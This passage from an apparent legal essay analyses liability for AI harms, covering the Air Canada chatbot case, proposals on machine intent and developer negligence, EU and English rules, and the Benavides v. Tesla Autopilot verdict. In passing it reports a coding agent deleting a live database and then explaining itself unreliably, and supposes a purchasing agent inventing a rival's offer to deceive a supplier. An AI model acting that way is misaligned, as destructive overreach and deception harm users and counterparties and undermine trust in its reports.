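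They also expect users to be careful. Language models often make false statements, so someone who asks for damaging claims about another person should check them before publishing. This is consistent with the tribunal's view that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer, because the situations differ. Someone who publishes an accusation puts another person's reputation at risk. Moffatt was relying on what a company said about its own refunds, which the company could check much more easily than a customer could.

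### Intent without a person

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that people should answer for what machines do, but they think the law can treat a machine's conduct as intentional. In their view, the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and has never used it only to describe what someone was thinking. They cite Lucy v. Zehmer, an American case in which a farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds.

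Under statutes on electronic contracts, two companies can already be bound by a contract made by their software, even if nobody at either company reviewed it. The intent to make the contract comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose. Gervais and Nay would extend this approach by using existing rules about agents and employers to attribute a machine's conduct to an identifiable person or company. The machine would not become a legal person or acquire any rights.

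Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that machines cannot have intentions. The two positions are closer than this implies, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does. The main difference is that Gervais and Nay want courts to examine how the system behaved. They ran experiments to see whether AI agents would keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures, and whether they would devise negotiating tactics that nobody had programmed. They report evidence of both.

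Suppose a company tells an agent to buy office furniture cheaply, and the agent invents a lower offer from a rival to bring down a supplier's price. Fraud requires more than carelessness, and nobody at the company knew about the lie. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the supplier could use the agent's messages to argue that the agent lied to achieve its goal. The court could then attribute that intent to the company. This seems right when the supplier is suing for money, because otherwise the company would keep the benefit of a lie that would have been fraud if an employee had told it. It seems less fair as grounds for imprisoning a manager who neither told the lie nor expected it. It would also be as hard as it was with the coding agents to establish what the agent registered when it wrote the message.

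### Legal duties for the machine itself

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons who can own property or vote. An agent would have a duty to obey certain laws, and its developers would design it to refuse when its user asked it to break them.

A duty of this kind gives engineers something to design for and courts a way to describe what went wrong. In the furniture example, a court could say that the agent broke the law against fraud without first having to find a human fraudster. But the proposal is better suited to willful wrongdoing than to mindless risk-taking. An agent about to invent an offer may be able to recognise that this is fraud. Air Canada's chatbot needed correct information to avoid its mistake. Refusing to break the law would not have helped, because nothing in its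 answer about refunds looked illegal.

The best argument for going further, and making a machine legally responsible for the harm it causes, comes from accidents in which no person was careless. If a delivery robot reverses into a pedestrian even though everyone who made and operated it took reasonable care, her negligence claim against them would fail. If the robot itself could be a defendant, she could sue it without having to find out which company's decision led to the accident.

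The law already treats companies as responsible parties, although they have no minds. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually count as "electronic persons", and Gervais and Nay point out that several US states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company. Such a company can own money and pay damages.

The usual objection to holding a machine liable is that it cannot pay, be deterred or answer for what it did. A company run by an AI system can pay only if someone gives it enough money. If its owner puts in $50,000 and it causes a $400,000 injury, the victim is left with $350,000 uncompensated and the owner loses only the $50,000. The law could require the company to carry insurance, but then the insurance would be what protects the victim, and it would protect her equally well if the system's owner had to carry it.

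Deterrence has to work through people too. A fine does not deter a robot that has no use for money, and engineers who could retrain it need a reason to do so. A fine can deter an ordinary company because its managers and shareholders lose money when it has to pay, and they can change how it operates. The Replit agent produced an explanation and an apology, but neither gave a reliable account of why it had deleted the database. We can still treat a machine as the source of a harm and switch it off, as Floridi and Sanders suggest, without expecting it to answer for the harm.

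The argument from careful humans does show that victims may need a legal claim when only the machine's conduct fell short. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was not at fault, could provide one. If the robot did not drive as a careful driver would have, a court would make the company that ran it pay.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds two gaps in this solution. First, employers are liable only for what employees do as part of their work. If an agent that is buying party supplies starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him, the fraud might fall outside that work. Second, the rule fails when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the model then acts for whoever runs it, not the developer. Neither gap would have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot was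 doing the job the airline had given it.

### Harms that nobody predicted

A developer who cannot blame the machine may argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Harm is easier to foresee when it is described more generally. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, after which he dies. His family will describe the risk as a scheduling agent giving patients the wrong priority, which is easy to foresee. The developer will describe it as an interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data that nobody predicted.

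American courts may consider foreseeability at three points: when the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, when the jury decides whether the developer was careless, and when the jury decides whether the harm was too remote. The legal test for carelessness already treats the risk in general terms. If two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they are equally negligent because they created the same risk.

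Some legal scholars think that AI undermines this system. They argue that if the people who built a model cannot predict its behaviour, we can hardly say that a reasonable person would have. Abungu replies that the unpredictability results from developers' decisions. Every engineer leaves some things out of a design. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, the developers of a large neural network specify what it should achieve and let training determine how. They could have used simpler systems that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but chose networks that perform better and are harder to understand. When they train an agent by rewarding good results, they also choose not to specify what it should do in each situation. Abungu argues that the unpredictability should not excuse developers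 from liability, because they accepted it in exchange for better performance.

He would change only the first of the three points, and only for physical or mental injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. He would have judges treat such an injury as foreseeable if it results from misuse, a malfunction, or the agent pursuing the wrong goals. The effect of this change depends on how each state decides whether there is a duty.

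| How the state decides | Example | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Presumes that a duty exists | Oregon | No change |
| Presumes a duty unless policy reasons outweigh it | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| Examines the facts of each case | New York | Treat injuries from an agent's misuse, malfunction or wrong goals as foreseeable |

In a state of the last kind, a judge might now dismiss the hospital case before a jury hears it. Abungu's rule would let the family reach a jury, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was not too remote from that carelessness. Most American courts already define duty broadly, as Choi notes, so the rule would matter most in states where courts do not.

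One objection to a wider duty is that it would not make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that it might encourage developers to choose more transparent designs, and that giving injured people access to a court is valuable in itself. The first answer depends on whether a more transparent design could do the same work. A decision tree can help rank patients, but it can't negotiate with a supplier or write software, so for many agents the real alternative is not to build them. Abungu accepts that the risks of these systems cannot be separated from their benefits. His argument is therefore a good reason not to let developers use unpredictability as an excuse, but it does not show that choosing an unpredictable system was careless. A jury would still have to weigh the dangers against the benefits and consider what testing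 or supervision would have reduced the danger.

His rule would also not have helped Moffatt, whose loss was only financial, or the founder whose database a coding agent deleted.

### Negligence for developers

Ramakrishnan examines the duty of the companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current chatbots and software agents. He defends negligence, with some changes, against the many scholars who want to replace it with a stricter rule for AI. One reason is that a duty of reasonable care covers many different ways a developer can cause harm, such as failing to protect a model from thieves, using an untested model inside the company, or giving a dangerous model to a customer who plainly cannot handle it.

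Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, fits some of them poorly. It generally covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. In the United States, juries may also have to ask whether the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design, but most of a model's behaviour emerges through trial and error in training rather than being designed directly by developers. If employees were supposed to review suspicious requests and missed one, there may be nothing wrong with the model. It is more useful to ask whether the company took enough care in testing, releasing and monitoring the model.

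Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could discourage useful releases. Suppose a model brings the public $10 million of benefits and causes $2 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent, while its developer earns $1 million from it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose money by releasing the model, even though people would be better off overall. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have to pay. The people harmed would then bear the $2 million themselves, which is what supporters of strict liability object to.

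Ramakrishnan admits that negligence has gaps of its own. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress, the victim may have no claim. The law recognises a duty to avoid financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. He calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This resembles the law-following proposal, but the duty belongs to the developer.

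Proving what the developer did wrong is also difficult, because most of the evidence is inside the company. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The tribunal in Moffatt's case similarly inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline could not explain. The inference is more reliable for gross failures than for ordinary mistakes, because even a carefully tested language model will sometimes get a refund policy wrong.

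Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Investigating a new danger creates records that a victim's lawyer could later use to show that the developer knew about the risk. A developer that never investigates has no such records, and it is not willfully blind either unless it already strongly suspected the danger. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts cannot solve this by changing the liability rules, and that governments or independent experts need the power to check that developers investigate the risks before anyone gets hurt.

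California has passed a law that bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The law would block the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but it would not by itself establish that a developer had been careless.

### Asking before a dangerous action

Engineers need more specific guidance than a duty of reasonable care to decide what an agent should do at a particular moment. A 2026 proposal for a "reasonable agent" standard includes the rule that an agent should confirm a high-risk action with a person before taking it. This rule follows from the Hand formula whenever asking takes little effort and a mistake could do serious harm, as when a coding agent is about to delete a database.

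The rule needs a definition of high risk that does not depend on the agent's judgement. An agent that mistakes real records for a test copy would have no reason to ask before deleting them. A list of actions that always require confirmation, such as deleting records, sending money or publishing something in the user's name, would be safer. Even so, the rule would not prevent every expensive mistake. Few people would put answering a question about refunds on such a list, and a chatbot could not sensibly ask Moffatt whether its own answer was right.

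Frequent questions can also make people careless. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation 200 times a day and only one request in 2,000 would cause harm. The user will see a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. She may well approve it too, just as operators stop watching a car that usually drives well. The agent should therefore ask rarely and state what the user stands to lose. "Delete the live database and all its backups?" gives her a real chance to stop a mistake, but "Continue?" does not. A company whose agent asks only questions like "Continue?" should not be able to shift the blame to the user because she clicked "yes".

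### English law after July 2026

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how English law deals with AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce is a group of legal experts with government support, chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The experts it consulted included Ryan Abbott, who proposed the "reasonable computer". The statement does not bind courts.

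The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". *FutureProof* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports the Taskforce's overall view that established principles of English law can deal with harm from AI, so England does not need separate rules for it.

An English court would probably decide a case like Moffatt's the same way. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the Taskforce concluded a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. Professionals can be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for not using it when a competent colleague would have. The second kind of liability is a step towards Abbott's view that people should sometimes be held responsible for doing a task without a machine, although the Taskforce compares the professional with other professionals, not with the machine.

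Developers' liability is less clear. According to Legal IT Insider, the Taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself. These conclusions are compatible if we distinguish firms that supply general models from firms that build agents for particular tasks. The supplier of a general model may not know that a hospital will use it to schedule operations, but a firm that builds the scheduling agent knows what it is for. A firm that does both will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

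A developer's responsibility may also continue after the sale. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the Taskforce's suggestion that a developer may take on a duty of care by continuing to update an application, and may also be liable for creating a "source of danger". The first suggestion could make developers reluctant to issue updates. A court could avoid this by treating a failure to repair a known fault as seriously as a careless update.

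### The European Union's revised rules on defective products

The European Union has chosen a stricter rule for some injuries. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and it expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

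An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Abbott leaves open the possibility that courts would compare each machine with the safest one available, which would be a stricter test.

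The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, a rule similar to the one Ramakrishnan wants for negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

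If a delivery robot covered by the directive reversed into a woman twice on a pavement in Berlin, she could argue that it had obviously malfunctioned. She would not need to know which part of the software had failed or whether an engineer should have noticed the fault.

Foreseeability still matters, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Proving that its own engineers didn't know about the defect is not enough. If other researchers had already published a test that would have revealed it, the defence should fail. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

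Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. The property must not be used solely for work, and the data must not be used for work at all. Moffatt's extra fare would not count, because it was neither an injury nor damage to property or data. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted bookings either, since it is a company and used the data for business. Both would have to rely on contract or national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

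Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, sells one under its own name, or substantially modifies another company's product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service. An airline that used another firm's chatbot without changing it or putting its own name on it would not normally count as a manufacturer.

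When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any one of them. A manufacturer still owes her the full amount if a careless third party, such as a remote operator, also contributed to the accident, but it may owe less if she was at fault herself. The directive lets national law decide how the companies divide the cost.

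## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides responsibility by percentage

When several parties are responsible for one injury, American courts often ask a jury to divide responsibility by percentage. A federal jury in Miami did this on 1 August 2025, in a case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jurors assigned 67 percent to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

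### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed to the traffic, but the driver had to hold the wheel and watch the road. McGee dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car was doing about 62 mph when it ran a stop sign and a flashing red light. It then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

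McGee had already settled with the victims' side, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, so Tesla was the only defendant, but the jury could still assign him a percentage of the responsibility. Tesla had successfully blamed a driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders and could not be accused of misusing the car.

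### Three missing safeguards

The plaintiffs claimed that the car was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. These are product liability claims, so the jurors could hold Tesla responsible without finding that any particular engineer had been careless. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test resembles the Hand formula, because an alternative is hardly reasonable if it costs too much or creates new dangers.

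The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards. The table compares their arguments with the replies that Tesla (2025) made when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

| Missing safeguard | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which limits a feature to suitable roads | McGee could use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for | More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only a hands-free Cadillac had geofencing |
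| A camera that watches the driver | Detecting hands on the wheel did not make McGee watch the road | Only four cars had such cameras |
| Automatic braking for objects outside the lane | The car detected the parked Tahoe but did not stop | No car in 2019 could have avoided the crash, and such braking would cause false alarms |

Tesla also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds. He had driven this road dozens of times and knew about the stop sign. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

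This is a good answer to the complaint about braking, since drivers expect a car to speed up when they press the accelerator, but it is weaker against the other two. If the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road, McGee would have had to steer without help, and he might have left the phone on the floor. Tesla calls this speculation, and nobody can be certain what he would have done. But in every claim about a missing safeguard, the jury has to judge what would have happened with it, and they only have to find that it would probably have helped.

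Tesla's comparisons with other cars matter because Florida juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made, but the comparisons are not conclusive. In a 1932 case, *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not yet carry radios. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions about technology and finds that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. The Cadillac and the four cars with cameras show that two of the safeguards were available in 2019, but the jury still had to decide whether leaving them out was unreasonable.

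### What the car detected

The Model S detected the Tahoe and correctly identified it as a hazard outside its lane. Tesla explains that this happened in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background to collect data for future features. Shadow mode could not steer or brake.

If this is right, the information the car used to control its speed did not include the Tahoe, so the car did not register the danger in the sense that matters for willful risk-taking. Its risk-taking would also have been mindless, as the Uber car's was for most of its approach, but for a different reason. Uber's software repeatedly mispredicted where Elaine Herzberg would go. One part of the Tesla's software had an accurate reading but could not act on it, because engineers had decided to keep that part separate from the brakes.

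The plaintiffs treated the detection as evidence that the car could have stopped. Tesla replied that a feature needs testing before it can control the brakes because false alarms are dangerous, which had also worried Uber's engineers. That concern is reasonable, but its weight depends on how often shadow mode was wrong. Tesla had good reason to wait if shadow mode raised one false alarm for every real hazard, but leaving it disconnected would be much harder to justify if it raised one for every thousand real hazards.

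### From percentages to dollars

The jury assessed Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, a total of $129 million in compensation. Tesla owes 33 percent of that, or $42.57 million. The $200 million in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million.

McGee's 67 percent comes to $86.43 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006, so the plaintiffs cannot collect his share from Tesla. They keep what he paid to settle, and if that was less than his share, they bear the difference. Under joint and several liability, they could have demanded the full $129 million from Tesla, less a credit for the settlement. Tesla would then have borne the risk that McGee could not pay, even though the jury found it only a third responsible.

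A post on the verdict by Marquette University Law School (2025) points out that if McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla himself, he would have collected nothing in most states, because they bar claims by people who bear more than half of the responsibility. In a state that only reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of responsibility, he would have recovered a third of his losses.

### Why 33 percent

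The jury did not use a formula to reach 33 percent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, lists two factors for juries to consider when they divide responsibility: how serious each party's conduct was, including whether the party knew about the risk or was indifferent to it, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. It gives no method for measuring or weighing these factors.

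The but-for test gives no reason to divide responsibility 67–33 rather than 50–50. If McGee had watched the road, there would have been no crash. If the jury was right about Tesla, a better design would also have prevented the crash. Each party's conduct was therefore necessary for the whole injury.

Suppose two jurors agree about all the facts. One gives most weight to how directly McGee caused the crash, since he was looking for a phone at 62 mph with his foot on the accelerator, and she assigns him 80 percent of the responsibility. The other thinks it is worse that Tesla sold thousands of cars with the same weakness, and assigns the company 60 percent. A judge could not point to a mistake by either juror. Jurors have to negotiate a single set of percentages, and they do not explain how they reached it. Mathematical methods for dividing responsibility are meant to make such judgements more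 systematic.

The result is consequential all the same. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million to the plaintiffs, before any punitive damages.

### Punishment for more than negligence

Florida allows punitive damages only if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. This is a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require. A defendant commits intentional misconduct if it knows that its conduct is wrong and that injury is highly probable, and goes ahead anyway. Gross negligence is conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's life, safety or rights.

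Gross negligence in this sense is closer to recklessness than to ordinary negligence. Tesla cites a Florida Supreme Court decision that compares the required disregard for life with manslaughter. The word "indifference" might also cover a company that never cared enough to find out about a danger, but a company that simply overlooked one should not have to pay punitive damages.

The jury could assign Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility by finding that a defective design or an inadequate warning contributed to the crash. To award the $200 million, it also had to find that Tesla consciously disregarded people's safety or was indifferent to it.

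The jury made no such finding about McGee, but only because he had settled and nobody asked the jury to punish him. He may well have been reckless, as Tesla insists, since he knew he was not looking at the road. The punitive award therefore does not show that the jurors thought Tesla's conduct was worse than his.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This reasoning confuses a party's share of responsibility for one injury with how culpable the party was. A company that knowingly sold cars with faulty brakes could deserve punishment even if a speeding driver bore most of the responsibility for a particular crash.

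### What Tesla knew about inattentive drivers

The plaintiffs based their case for punitive damages on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents. They cited a company representative's testimony to argue that Tesla had not studied whether drivers followed its rules or how quickly they could react. The judge let the jury hear about other Autopilot accidents, but only as evidence that Tesla knew about them.

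Tesla replied that it had studied how Autopilot affected drivers' awareness. Its engineers had considered that people might stop paying attention, or use Autopilot on roads where it wasn't recommended. From August 2016, a "three strikes" rule disabled Autopilot for drivers who ignored its warnings. Tesla concluded that the evidence showed, at most, that experts disagreed about whether it did enough.

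Tesla's precautions are a reason to doubt that it was indifferent, but they also show that it had foreseen both of the problems the plaintiffs complained about. McGee's history makes Tesla's position harder, because Autopilot had locked him out before for not keeping his hands on the wheel, yet it was available to him on the night of the crash. Tesla answers that he was holding the wheel that night, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor, which is why the plaintiffs wanted a camera.

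Tesla's main legal argument relies on Tesla v. Banner, a Florida appeals court decision from earlier in 2025 about a fatal crash in a 2018 Model 3. The court did not let the plaintiff seek punitive damages. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. A federal court applying Florida law must normally follow such a decision if the facts are essentially the same.

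Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the Benavides trial, thought the facts in Banner were different. Before the trial, she wrote that the Banner court seemed to have had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have corrected it, or that other manufacturers had avoided it. Tesla disputes this and says the plaintiff in Banner had relied on much the same material.

Following industry standards is a better defence against punishment than against liability. A company that follows them has some reason to believe that its design is acceptable, so it is less likely to be consciously disregarding a risk. Compliance is not a complete defence, because a company may learn from its own accident reports that the standards do not work. The appeal court will therefore have to consider what Tesla had learned by 2019, as well as what other manufacturers were doing.

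The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding data from the crash. Judge Bloom ruled that the alleged concealment was irrelevant to punitive damages, because nothing Tesla did after the crash could have caused the injuries. According to Electrek, she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanction reflects badly on Tesla's honesty in court, but it is not evidence that the company disregarded a risk in 2019.

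### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

If the appeals court upholds the finding of liability, the biggest question will be how much the law allows in punitive damages. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each possible answer, assuming its share of the compensation stays the same.

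| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury decided | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share of the compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The refusal will save Tesla money on damages only if the punitive award is reduced to less than about $17 million or thrown out.

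The second row comes from a Florida statute that limits punitive damages to $500,000 or three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant", whichever is greater. If that compensation is the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the jury's punitive award was well below it. If it is only Tesla's share, the award exceeded the limit by more than $72 million. Tesla supports the second reading with the example of a defendant that is 1 percent responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant owes $3,000 in compensation, but on the first reading it could owe $900,000 in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

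The example is less striking than it looks, because the statute would allow $500,000 even on Tesla's reading. That reading also has an odd result. Suppose two companies disregard the same danger in the same way, and each contributes to a separate accident with $30 million of losses. In one accident a careless driver bears 90 percent of the responsibility, and in the other nobody else is at fault. For the same conduct, the first company could owe at most $9 million in punitive damages and the second could owe $90 million. Tesla's reading still fits the statute's wording better, because the plaintiffs were never entitled to collect the full $129 million from Tesla.

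The third row is Tesla's argument under the US Constitution, which forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. The Supreme Court tells judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. It has also suggested that when the compensation is substantial, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount.

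The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to reverse the judgment against Tesla or at least apply the lower limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups the same day, argues that the jury held Tesla liable for leaving out further safety features only because it had included one. The groups warn that manufacturers will stop offering such features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

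This argument overlooks how a driver-assistance feature can create the need for other safeguards. People pay less attention when a car steers itself well, as the Uber crash showed, so the maker of such a car has a reason to monitor its drivers that the maker of an ordinary car does not. The warning about incentives may still be right, though. If a feature prevents many more crashes than it causes, and fear of punitive damages keeps it off the road, more people will die. Knowing whether a feature does prevent that many crashes requires figures for all drivers, which the facts of one crash cannot provide.

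The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

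### No percentage for the car

The jurors divided all of the responsibility between a person and a company. They assigned none to the car, and its failure to stop counted only as evidence about Tesla's design.

Assigning the car a share of the responsibility would have harmed the victims. If the jury had assigned it 20 percent, the car would have owed $25.8 million of the compensation and had no money to pay it. Without joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could not have collected that share from anyone else. A manufacturer would therefore have an incentive to persuade juries that its machine had acted by itself.

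Jurors might be receptive to this. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, who read about an AI system that hacks into people's bank accounts and takes money. They rated how much each party caused the loss and how much it was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had told the AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

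The second experiment had about 160 participants and varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the harmful method, but it made no further difference if the AI also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted deliberately and without outside control. This would partly explain why the jury put most of the responsibility on McGee, who was pressing the accelerator himself.

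In the third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person's average blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. The AI's blame for asking was about 25, compared with 50 for a human user who asked for the same thing. People blamed the AI a good deal, but less than they blamed a person in the same role.

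Research on cars is more divided. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans. Edmond Awad and colleagues found a different result in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants judged cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. If the plaintiffs are right about the design, the Key Largo crash is closest to this last case, although the jury was judging the company that made the machine.

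### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added the company that had built the AI. About 80 people read each of two stories. In one, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not run the tests. The first company took a risk willfully and the second may have done so mindlessly, but participants rated the two similarly for causing the loss and for blame.

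Florida law treats this difference as important, because only the first company would clearly have disregarded a known danger. The experiment does not prove that ordinary people think the difference unimportant, because the stories also differed in what the user did. He asked for the hacking in the first story and only for money in the second. A company that skips an obvious safety test may also seem as indifferent as one that ignores the result. A better test would keep the user's behaviour the same and change only what the company knew.

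Mentioning the developer lowered people's ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Although the user's actions were the same, the average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28.

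These ratings cannot predict a jury's percentages, because the participants read a short story about hacking without hearing evidence or deliberating, and their ratings did not have to add up to 100. But the results suggest that the list of parties on a verdict form could affect how a jury divides responsibility. If the Miami jury could also have assigned shares to the supplier of the car's cameras and the authority that maintained the junction, it might have put less than 67 percent on McGee, even if it judged his driving just as harshly.

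## Calculating each agent's share of responsibility

The jurors in the Tesla case had no formula for their percentages. Computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate such numbers from a description of what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. Their formulas measure different things, so two of them can give different shares for the same accident even when everyone agrees on the facts.

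### How close an act came to being decisive

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by the but-for test none of them caused it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by counting how many other things would have to change before one agent's act became decisive. If that number is k, the agent's degree of responsibility is

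1 / (k + 1)

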